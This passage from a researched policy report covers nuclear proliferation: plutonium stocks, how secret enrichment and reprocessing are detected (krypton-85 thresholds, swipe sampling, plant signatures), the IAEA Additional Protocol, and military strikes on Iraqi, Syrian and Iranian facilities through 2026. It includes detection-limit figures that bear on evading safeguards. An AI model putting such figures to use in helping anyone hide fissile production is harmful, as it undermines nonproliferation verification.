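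The IAEA concluded in June 2026 that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. EurAsian Times (2026) reports a Chinese accusation that Japan has built up its arms industry under civilian cover. It also cites an estimate by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that Japan's plutonium stock could supply several thousand warheads. The estimate covers all 44.4 tonnes, more than three-quarters of which Japan would first have to bring back from Europe.

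Japanese politics has made the subject more sensitive. *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi called in July for a more open debate about nuclear weapons, while the government considered revising its 1967 pledge not to make, own or host them. In an April poll, 75% of respondents wanted to keep the pledge. Japan already has the material and the industry, so its restraint depends mostly on public opinion, inspection and the American alliance.

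### Surplus plutonium as reactor fuel

The United States has moved back towards plutonium fuel. It had been diluting surplus weapons plutonium and burying it in New Mexico, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina (Department of Energy 2026). The department opened applications for the material in October 2025, and on 27 May 2026 it began negotiations with five companies (Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear) over nearly 20 tonnes. The companies would pay for the processing plants and would have to submit plans for security and safeguards.

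This plutonium is weapons-grade, so the dispute about reactor-grade material does not apply to it. Twenty tonnes is about 2,500 significant quantities. nuclear-news' *Nuclear Startups Are in "Advanced Negotiations" to Buy Cold War Plutonium* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the US government has never before made weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubts that the government will impose adequate standards on the companies (Wilkins, *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*, 2025). The United States has no mixed-oxide reactors to burn the plutonium in (Kovac, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, 2026). In September, the South Carolina Environmental Law Project demanded a public environmental review (*Public Interest Groups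 Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*, 2026).

Burning the plutonium would have a security benefit, because whatever remained would be inside highly radioactive used fuel and would contain more of the heavier isotopes. Until then, the companies would have to move, store and process it at more sites, which increases the risk of theft. Reprocessing the used fuel later would also reduce the benefit, and the department says it wants the programme to encourage American recycling technology.

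The government is also funding related research. *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that eight projects will share up to $50 million to work on transuranic fuels, which contain plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026) reports that in December the Department of Energy chose the three states for talks about hosting "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include reprocessing.

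None of this changes what the United States can do, since it has had thousands of warheads for decades, but it may have a larger effect on other countries. When American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up reprocessing in the 1970s, the United States was abandoning it too. American officials would find it harder to press an ally to do the same while American companies were recycling plutonium with official support.

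## How well secret production can be detected

The chance of detection depends heavily on how a state makes its fissile material. A reactor is hard to hide from satellites. A reprocessing plant is harder to recognise from above, but it releases a gas that instruments can pick up many kilometres away. A centrifuge plant releases almost nothing, and outsiders have usually learned of one from human sources or by tracing purchases.

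### Three kinds of plant compared

The table compares plants big enough to make ten significant quantities a year. The ratings are judgements. Most of the numbers come from the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) and Schoeppner's *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (2018).

| Sign | Production reactor | Reprocessing plant | Centrifuge plant |
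|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and power use | Strong: about 250 megawatts of heat | Weak | Weak: 0.3 to 1.6 megawatts of electricity |
| Buildings | Strong: large, with special features | Moderate: thick walls, clearest during construction | Weak: about 10,000 square metres of ordinary-looking floor |
| Gases and particles | Moderate: small leaks of radioactive gas | Strong: krypton-85, sometimes detectable 100 km away | Weak: roughly 0.1 to 10 grams of HEU a year |
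| Procurement | Moderate | Moderate | Strong if the state buys parts abroad |
| People | Strong: several hundred, together with reprocessing | Strong: several hundred, together with the reactor | Moderate: dozens for a small plant, more for a large one |
| Overall | 1 (easiest to detect) | 2 | 3 (hardest to detect) |

Reactors are hard to hide because they give off so much heat. The National Academies compare 250 megawatts of heat to the output of a small city and call hiding plutonium production "practically impossible". Even a reactor making only one significant quantity of plutonium a year would give off about 25 megawatts. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon is about that size, and American analysts confirmed that it had started up in 1986 when they saw steam rising from its cooling tower.

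Reprocessing plants come second. They usually have a long, narrow, heavily shielded building, but Schoeppner finds little else to distinguish them from other industrial sites on satellite images. After Israel destroyed Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007, nobody identified a reprocessing plant to go with it. But a reprocessing plant needs irradiated fuel, so a state without a reactor also has to build one in secret. A state with a declared reactor has to take fuel that inspectors have counted.

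Centrifuge plants are the hardest to detect. The National Academies estimate that 10,000 machines would draw about 300 kilowatts. Wood and colleagues give a figure of 160 watts per square metre, which would put the draw at 1.6 megawatts, still less than a hundredth of the reactor's heat. Milan quotes Kemp as saying that a single diesel generator could power a plant making one bomb's worth of HEU a year. The best chance of detection is often before the plant runs, when the state is buying parts or recruiting specialists.

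All three kinds of plant need workers who might reveal the secret. The National Academies think a complete secret weapons programme would need at least several hundred people. South Africa's programme employed about 1,000 over its lifetime, though never more than 300 at once, and thousands more worked in the country's acknowledged uranium industry.

Outsiders also have the best chance of noticing a programme during production. Finished material gives off radiation that instruments can detect only within about 100 metres, and a building the size of a house could hold enough for hundreds of weapons. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, it gave the IAEA its production records and access to its former staff. Even so, inspectors could confirm its stock of HEU only to within about 25 kg, or roughly one bomb's worth.

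### Krypton-85 from reprocessing

Krypton-85 is a radioactive gas that forms when uranium splits in a reactor and stays in the fuel until a reprocessing plant cuts the fuel open. It hardly reacts with anything, and rain doesn't wash it out of the air. It has a half-life of 10.8 years, so it lasts long enough to travel.

Governments have monitored krypton-85 for intelligence since early in the Cold War. British aircraft secretly collected air over the Soviet Union so analysts could estimate how much plutonium the country was making. The formal programme ended in 1958, but the Royal Air Force and later American U-2 spy planes flew similar missions well into the 1960s. In the 1980s, independent scientists estimated the total Soviet plutonium stock from published measurements of krypton-85 in the northern hemisphere. They subtracted what American plants had released and attributed most of the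 rest to the Soviet Union. In the 1990s, Russia installed detection equipment from the CIA in its embassy in Pyongyang.

Schoeppner reports the amounts of plutonium separation that air samples can reveal at different distances. These figures come from measurements around a plant at Karlsruhe, Germany.

| Distance from plant | Smallest detectable rate of plutonium separation | Time to separate one significant quantity at that rate |
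|---|---|---|
| 0.7 km | 2 grams a week | About 80 years |
| 5 km | 40 grams a week | About 4 years |
| 40 km | 200 grams a week | About 1 year |
| 130 km | 1,000 grams a week | About 2 months |

Detection depends heavily on local conditions. At 60 km from the Tokai plant in Japan, the smallest detectable production rate was 6,300 grams a week, or a significant quantity every ten days.

The main obstacle to detecting secret reprocessing is the krypton-85 already in the air from decades of reprocessing. Schöppner, Walker and Glaser (2015) put this background at 1.3 becquerels per cubic metre (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Laboratories can measure concentrations below 0.01 becquerels per cubic metre. But where existing reprocessing plants have a moderate effect, their emissions make the background vary by 0.05 to 0.5 becquerels per cubic metre, so a small secret plant's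 gas can soon no longer be distinguished from the fluctuations. In Europe, emissions from France and Britain had made a search practically impossible when Schoeppner wrote.

Krypton-85 is much better for watching a known plant than for finding a hidden one. Schoeppner calculates that a detector in south-western Jordan would pick up the gas from Israel's plant at Dimona on about 10% of days if the plant separated 18 kg of plutonium a year. A detector in Pyongyang, 100 km from Yongbyon, would detect the gas on about 15% of the days when the plant there released it, but detectors outside North Korea probably would not. Two or three stations downwind of either plant would be enough to verify a shutdown.

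Schoeppner proposes searching for an unknown plant by taking air samples at random places. A plant separating one significant quantity a month makes krypton-85 detectable over about 23,000 square kilometres on average. In a region of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of the United States, a single sample would have roughly a 1 in 430 chance of falling within that area. About 50 samples a day would give a 90% chance of detecting the plant before it had separated a significant quantity. Detecting a plant that took a year to separate that much would require about 150 samples a day.

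Searching one large region would take fifty environmental samples a day, or more than 18,000 a year. That is about 45 times the number the IAEA now analyses, which averages a little over 400 a year.

Estimates of how much detection is practical have become more pessimistic. The National Academies cite a 1999 IAEA study in which 26 stations would probably detect a secret reprocessing plant in the most plausible parts of a million square kilometres of the Middle East. Schoeppner and Glaser (2016), in *Present and future potential of krypton-85*, concluded that only plants separating at least one significant quantity a week were detectable at a reasonable cost. The later studies share authors, so they do not independently confirm each other, but they model the krypton-85 background and its fluctuations in detail.

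If all reprocessing stopped, the background would decay, and after 30 years a search would need only about a tenth as many samples. Civilian reprocessing therefore makes secret reprocessing harder to detect, even when all the civilian plutonium is under inspection.

### Dust inside a plant

Inspectors who can enter a building have a much more powerful method, which is to wipe its surfaces with cotton cloth. The IAEA began doing this in Iraq, where inspectors could not take conventional samples from a bombed site and wiped the debris with cotton towels instead. The agency says its instruments can now detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium.

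A single particle can show how far a plant has enriched uranium, or whether the material has been in a reactor. The age of separated plutonium shows when the fuel was reprocessed. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had reprocessed fuel once, but *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) recounts that the IAEA's samples pointed to three campaigns. The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium North Korea had.

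The same paper considers whether detectors for neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, could have measured North Korea's hidden reprocessing waste. A one-tonne detector 25 metres from the waste of a full reactor core would need a year or two. At 100 metres, with the operating reactor nearby, it would need 50 to 200 years.

Particles also need careful interpretation. When inspectors found traces of HEU at Natanz in 2003, Iran might have made it secretly, or it might have arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. Wood and colleagues report that the evidence suggested a foreign origin. The finding still exposed Iran's dealings with a foreign supplier.

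The National Academies judge sampling to be highly effective at declared or suspected sites. Its major weakness is that inspectors must first know which building to enter.

### Kemp's search for a sign of enrichment

Centrifuge plants leak very little because most of their pipes run below atmospheric pressure. The IAEA's 1999 study estimated that a plant making one significant quantity of HEU a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. A network of 26 air-sampling stations looked promising for detecting reprocessing across a region, but it would detect centrifuge plants in only a tiny fraction of that region.

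Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposed looking for the conversion plant that supplies the centrifuges. Conversion plants handle uranium hexafluoride above atmospheric pressure, so they leak much more of it than the centrifuges do. In damp air the gas turns into fine particles of uranyl fluoride, a compound that does not occur naturally. Detecting uranium alone would not be enough, because ordinary dust also contains uranium with the same isotopes.

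Kemp estimated that a conversion plant supplying one bomb's worth of HEU a year would leak about 10 grams of gas a day. In a weather model, the resulting particles made up about one part per billion of the dust in city air 200 to 300 km from the plant. Laboratories can measure some other substances at that level, so detecting the plant from air samples was plausible.

It depended, however, on three untested assumptions: that the leak rate from a single American plant of the 1960s applied to other plants, that other conversion plants in the region would add no background, and that someone would develop a suitable detector. Two years later, *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010) noted that nobody had published measured leak rates for conversion or centrifuge plants.

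In a broader review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, Kemp (2016) reported that no robust system was in use for detecting secret nuclear programmes through the environment. The reasons included cost, inadequate detectors, uncertainty about the signals and simple countermeasures. Kemp thought more research could help, but that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods. In a 2018 interview for MIT News' *Explained*, he still hoped for a detector cheap enough to install in small solar-powered boxes around a country.

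### Four discoveries

Past discoveries fit this assessment. None of the four enrichment efforts in the table is known to have been found by detecting emissions from a distance.

| Programme or site | Who found or revealed it | Main evidence | Time since work began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme, 1991 | Inspectors with a UN mandate | Visits, samples and documents after the Gulf War | About 10 years |
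| Natanz, 2002 | An Iranian opposition group | Apparently information from people | 15 to 17 years for the programme, much less for the plant |
| Fordow, 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | Secret sources and satellite images | 2 to 7 years |
| Yongbyon centrifuge plant, 2010 | North Korea | A tour for an American scientist | Under 2 years for the plant, about a decade for the programme |

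#### Iraq

Iraq's secret programme was the worst failure of the inspection system. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha. Iraq did part of the secret work in other, undeclared buildings there, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The Office of Technology Assessment told the US Congress in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that the aftermath of the Gulf War had exposed the limits of safeguards.

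Inspectors in Iraq did not get a full picture quickly, even with the far stronger powers the UN Security Council gave them in 1991. According to exportcontrols.info, major revelations followed the August 1995 defection of Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the nuclear programme. Outsiders learned only then of Iraq's 1990 crash effort to make a bomb from safeguarded HEU.

In 2002 American intelligence made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded the following year, partly for that reason. Inspectors found no revived programme.

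#### Natanz and Fordow

Signs of a secret Iranian centrifuge programme had appeared in public by 1995, but Natanz did not become public until August 2002, when an opposition group revealed it. Where the group got its information remains unclear. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants there. The programme had stayed secret for more than 15 years, but Natanz was exposed nearly four years before regular enrichment began there.

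Fordow is a smaller plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence on 25 September 2009, four days after Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site for some time, and Iran had probably realised this. Iran said construction had begun in 2007, but satellite images showed work there between 2002 and 2004. Either way, governments learned about Fordow before it began enriching uranium around the end of 2011.

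#### North Korea

North Korea has used both routes, so they can be compared within one country. American intelligence spotted the plutonium reactor while it was under construction. Reports from 2002 described an enrichment programme using Khan's technology, but Wood and colleagues found that no evidence of a plant had emerged by July 2008.

In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a modern hall at Yongbyon with what its engineers said were 2,000 centrifuges. *Monitoring nuclear weapons*, on the website of Decision Sciences, a company that sells detection equipment, says the plant had remained hidden until that tour. Inspectors had been at Yongbyon until April 2009, so North Korea apparently equipped the hall in about a year and a half, at one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world.

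Researchers outside government publicly identified a suspected second enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, in 2018. In 2024, North Korea published photographs of a centrifuge hall that analysts linked to Kangson. No inspector has visited the Kangson site. Estimates of North Korea's HEU vary widely, partly because analysts are unsure how many enrichment plants the country has.

#### How good the record is

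The National Academies say the United States has a good record of detecting secret nuclear weapons programs. According to their study, it learned of every known weapons effort relatively early and identified the main production plants before they had made a significant amount of fissile material. Iraq counts as a success by this standard because it had not yet made enough material for a bomb.

That assessment is too generous, because a list of known cases leaves out any programme that nobody discovered, and Iraq would have been much closer to a bomb if it had not invaded Kuwait. The study also predates the North Korean tour, and nobody outside the country knows whether North Korea had already made a significant quantity of HEU by then. Still, the record should worry a government planning a secret plant, since Iran failed to keep either of its two main enrichment plants secret until the plant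 was ready to use.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked whether states were diverting material they had declared. Iraq had kept its most important work outside the declared system, so the agency's members agreed that it should also look for undeclared activities. Some reforms needed no new treaty. Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue's *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme* explains that inspectors began taking swipe samples in 1996 under their existing rights, starting with enrichment plants and shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material.

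Other changes needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 provides to the IAEA in states that accept it.

| | Standard agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also mines, research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges |
| Routine access | Declared plants | Also other buildings at nuclear sites, and other places where the agency has a question to settle |
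| Swipe samples | Where inspectors already have access | Also at the additional places |
| Undeclared sites | A "special inspection", which needs the state's cooperation | Access at short notice, usually 24 hours, with reasons |
| Air sampling across a region | No | Only if the IAEA's governing board approves |

The North Korean case showed the weakness of special inspections. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two sites it suspected of holding reprocessing waste. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

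Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors still need a reason to visit a particular place. In the 2018 interview, Kemp says the IAEA had used its extra rights in Iran for at least 60 visits to places outside the declared nuclear programme, but that the most powerful insights had come from traditional intelligence. Tips and inspections therefore work best together. An intelligence agency may suspect a building but have no proof, and an inspector taking samples with a cotton cloth can then settle the question within weeks.

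Without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can confirm that declared material is still in peaceful use, but it cannot credibly conclude that a country has no secret plants. Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016) point out in *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that even with the protocol, the agency has to prove that such plants do not exist. They expect better commercial satellite images and more sensitive krypton measurements to help.

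Governments can also withdraw access. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, stopped applying it in 2006, applied it again from 2016 to 2021, and has restricted even ordinary inspections since the attacks of 2025.

### Difficulty and the fear of exposure

Carlson (2022), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, still considers the difficulty of developing enrichment and reprocessing a major obstacle to proliferation. He also notes that states seeking weapons have usually tried to build these plants in secret. Secrecy is expensive, so some of the apparent difficulty comes from having to hide. The Office of Technology Assessment's cost estimates combine the cost of secrecy with the cost of working without expert help, so the share due to secrecy cannot be determined from them.

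For an industrial country that wants plutonium, fear of exposure is probably a bigger barrier than technical difficulty. Such a country could build a small reactor, but other governments would have years to notice it and respond. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, before technical difficulty had stopped them. Difficulty mattered more for a country like Libya, which could not get centrifuges to enrich uranium even while its programme was secret.

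The centrifuge weakened both parts of the barrier, especially visibility. Kemp calls detecting a secret centrifuge programme enormously difficult. The evidence supports this well if he means detection by remote instruments, but less well if he also includes informants, intercepted messages and the tracking of purchases.

A state that chooses centrifuges can be fairly confident that nobody will identify its plant from satellite heat images alone. But someone involved may talk, and the state may not know that its plant has been discovered until another government announces it. That uncertainty is still a deterrent, though it is weaker and harder to measure than the near-certainty that someone will notice a reactor.

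Detection also has to lead to action that stops production. American intelligence identified Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta early. The United States cut off aid in 1977 and again in 1979, years before Pakistan had enough HEU for a weapon, but Pakistan still finished the plant.

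## Military attacks on production facilities

Governments that discover a secret plant can protest, impose sanctions or bomb it. Production sites are the obvious target because they are large, stay in one place and take years to replace. Design work is harder to destroy because designers can work in almost any office and keep copies of their calculations, but a state that loses its only reactor loses its source of plutonium. In 1943, before any nuclear weapon existed, Norwegian saboteurs and then American bombers attacked a plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, that made heavy water for Germany's reactor research.

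A reactor is easier to disable permanently than a centrifuge plant. It is a single structure, and the state may have needed a foreign supplier to build it. A state can put a centrifuge plant under a mountain and replace its thousands of identical machines a few hundred at a time. Bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material over a wide area, so attackers have reason to strike before it starts up, as Israel did at Osirak and al-Kibar.

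| Attack | What it destroyed or damaged | Estimated delay | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, June 1981 | A French-supplied research reactor | Disputed, from almost none to several years | Began a secret enrichment programme |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, September 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | Apparently permanent | Cleared the site and denied that it had been a reactor |
| Natanz, Iran, sabotage from about 2009 to 2021 | About 1,000 centrifuges at first, more later | From almost none to two years for the first attack | Replaced the machines and enriched further |
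| Iran, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants, a conversion plant and others | A few months to two years | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA |
| Iran, from 28 February 2026 | A heavy-water plant and the entrances at Natanz | No reliable estimate | Kept its uranium and refused access to the bombed sites |

The table leaves out attacks that governments considered and dropped. In 1994 the United States prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but its commanders expected this to start a war that would kill a very large number of people in South Korea. Attackers have mostly chosen countries that could not retaliate on that scale, so the attacks in the table are a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

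### Osirak

France agreed in the mid-1970s to sell Iraq the Osirak research reactor and built it at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. Saboteurs damaged some of its components in France in 1979, and Iranian aircraft hit the site in September 1980 with little effect. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor shortly before it was due to start. The raid killed ten Iraqis and a French technician, and the UN Security Council condemned it unanimously.

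The bombs did not destroy the reactor's fuel. France had already delivered about 12 kg of weapons-grade HEU, a little under half a significant quantity, and this fuel stayed in Iraq under inspection. Nine years later, Iraq planned to use it, along with other material, in a crash effort to build a bomb.

France discussed replacing the reactor but never did, and Iraq turned to enrichment. In September 1981 Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, after about twenty months in detention, to lead the secret work. Former Iraqi scientists have said the programme grew from a few hundred people to about 7,000.

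Whether the Osirak raid helped or hurt Israel's cause is still disputed. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that it did not delay Iraq much. The reactor was a poor source of secret plutonium because French staff would have worked there and IAEA inspectors would have visited. Reiter also thinks the attack probably made Saddam more committed to getting a bomb.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, reaches a more mixed verdict. She finds that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid, only scientists exploring the option with uneven political support. The attack set off a secret programme but forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. She concludes that Iraq was nonetheless on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later, and that preventive attacks can raise the long-term risk.

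Defenders of the raid point to its outcome, as Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, did when he thanked Israel for making the American task easier. Saddam's ambition also seems to have predated the raid. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that he was already talking in the late 1970s about how an Arab bomb would help in a war against Israel. The word "threshold" also overstates the progress of a programme that still lacked the material for one bomb.

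Neither side can show what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. If Saddam would have started secret enrichment anyway, the raid removed one of his two routes to a bomb and was a gain for Israel. If he would have relied on Osirak, the raid replaced a reactor that foreigners could watch with a programme they did not know about. The programme's growth after 1981 favours Braut-Hegghammer's account, but Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which gave Saddam another reason to want the bomb.

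Six weeks of air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme. According to the US Air Force's own survey of the war, its target list on the eve of the bombing included two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later found more than twenty and finished dismantling the programme.

### Al-Kibar

Syria's reactor stood in the desert near the Euphrates. American intelligence had noticed the building on satellite images but did not know what it was for. In early 2007, according to the journalist David Makovsky, Israeli agents copied photographs from a computer belonging to Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. The photographs showed the inside of the reactor, which North Koreans had helped to build and which was much like their own at Yongbyon.

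American officials later said construction had begun in 2001, so Syria had hidden the reactor for about six years. A reactor gives off no heat until it runs, and this one looked from above like an ordinary square building. Satellites would probably have exposed it soon after it started, but by then bombing it would have been far more dangerous.

The CIA was confident that the building in Syria was a reactor, and estimated that it could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons within about a year of reaching full power. The agency was less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because it could not find a reprocessing plant. President Bush preferred diplomacy, but Israel destroyed the building on the night of 5–6 September 2007. Israel said nothing in public, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

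Syria cleared the ruins within weeks and put up another building. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found traces of processed uranium. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council. In *Syria*, a British statement to the board, Farrey (2026) credits the country with "significant steps" to address the legacy of the Assad regime and help settle safeguards issues that had been open for fifteen years.

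The al-Kibar raid is the clearest success among these attacks, because nobody has found evidence that Syria tried again. Syria had relied heavily on North Korea and could not easily replace what it had lost, whereas Iraq had its own scientists and the money to try another route. The civil war that began in 2011 would probably have ended any new Syrian attempt, so the raid is only part of the explanation.

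### Sabotage at Natanz

Saboteurs have tried to get a similar result in Iran without open war. The Stuxnet computer virus, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. American officials estimated that it delayed Iran's programme by up to two years, while sceptics noted that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. An explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz in July 2020, and an attack in April 2021 cut the plant's power and damaged more machines. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich to 60% for the first time. It had other reasons to pressure Western governments, but the timing suggests that the sabotage at least sped up the decision. Four years later, the stock of 60% enriched uranium that Iran began building that month had become the main reason for concern about its programme.

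### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The IAEA lists seven affected facilities that had contained declared nuclear material: one enrichment plant at Fordow, two enrichment plants at Natanz, and a conversion plant and three fuel plants at Isfahan. The attacks also damaged an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab. Thirteen other declared facilities were not affected. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

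President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment plants. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon's spokesman soon afterwards put it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding an industry that could fuel power reactors would take years, but a state that already has uranium enriched to 60% needs only a small plant to bring it to weapons grade. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials later said the damage had stopped all enrichment, and adds that the 60% stock had probably survived.

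The bombing also prevented an inspection of Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but the agency still does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says the plant also came under attack.

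Iran responded to the attacks by suspending cooperation with the IAEA, under a law its president signed on 2 July 2025. Iran accused the agency of failing to condemn the attacks, and The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reports that Iran also claimed inspectors would pass secrets to the attackers. But Grossi, the agency's head, had reminded its board of resolutions that call armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law, and had said that such facilities must never be attacked.

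Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on terms for new inspections in Cairo in September 2025. By November, IAEA inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the agency's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

The bombing was only one cause of the breakdown in inspections. Inspectors had not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities at several sites. But inspectors were still measuring Iran's most dangerous nuclear material until the strikes, and they have not seen it since.

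### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising them on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* notes that Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, repeatedly said that destroying the nuclear programme was one of their main aims.

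The known damage to nuclear sites was modest compared with the damage in 2025. The IAEA used commercial satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab. A structure about 350 metres from the power reactor at Bushehr was also damaged. A hit on the reactor itself could have caused a serious release of radiation because, unlike Osirak, it was already operating.

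The IAEA's reports in June differed very little from those in February, just before the war. This similarity is weak evidence about the effect of the bombing, because inspectors had visited only Bushehr and had to rely on satellite images and Iran's own statements for everything else.

The campaign has been far more disruptive than the single raids of 1981 and 2007. AP's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) described a fragile ceasefire in early June, with Iran still holding the Strait of Hormuz, the United States blockading Iranian ports and fuel prices high around the world. In October, Murphy's *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) reported that US Vice President JD Vance wanted a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity before the war could end. Two bombing campaigns had evidently not convinced the United States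 that the capacity was gone.

### The missing stockpile

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. The estimate is reliable because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the material. This stock amounted to at most a little over ten significant quantities. Iran also had 184.1 kg enriched up to 20% and just over 6 tonnes enriched up to 5%.

Uranium enriched to 60% needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, so a hidden plant with 2% of Iran's pre-attack capacity could bring the whole stock to that level in about a year. Destroying 98% of the centrifuges would therefore not remove the danger that Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium.

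Much of the material seems to have survived. Before the 2026 war, the IAEA identified the tunnels at Isfahan as a store for uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. Diplomats told The Jerusalem Post that the tunnels appeared largely unharmed, although the 2025 strikes had hit the entrance. ThePrint reported in February that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the uranium enriched to 60% was intact.

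The IAEA said in its report of 1 September 2026 that it could not establish the current size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By November 2026 inspectors had gone seventeen months without checking material that they should check every month. Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council in October that checks were continuing at Bushehr, but that plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to less than 5% and was never the main concern.

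A settlement briefly looked close in June 2026. US officials read journalists a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Diluting the 60% uranium to reactor-fuel level would make any given plant take about fourteen times as long to enrich it to 90%, but the material would remain in Iran.

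The United States and Iran soon disagreed about inspections. On 22 June, American officials said that Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back (AFP, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). Two days later, Iran said that inspectors could visit the enrichment sites only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It had delayed that step for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry replied that the American and Israeli attacks had caused any non-compliance (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). But the attacks cannot explain the breach the board had found before the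 first strike. Speaking for the United States, Britain, France and Germany, Farrey said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors from the damaged sites.

In November Iran ruled out sending the uranium abroad. Reuters' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026) reported that its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said not a single particle would leave the country. This does not strictly contradict the June memorandum, because Iran could dilute the uranium at home. But it rules out removal, which is the surest solution because a state can enrich diluted uranium again. On 19 November, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the same four governments had again demanded access.

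### Plants, material and skills

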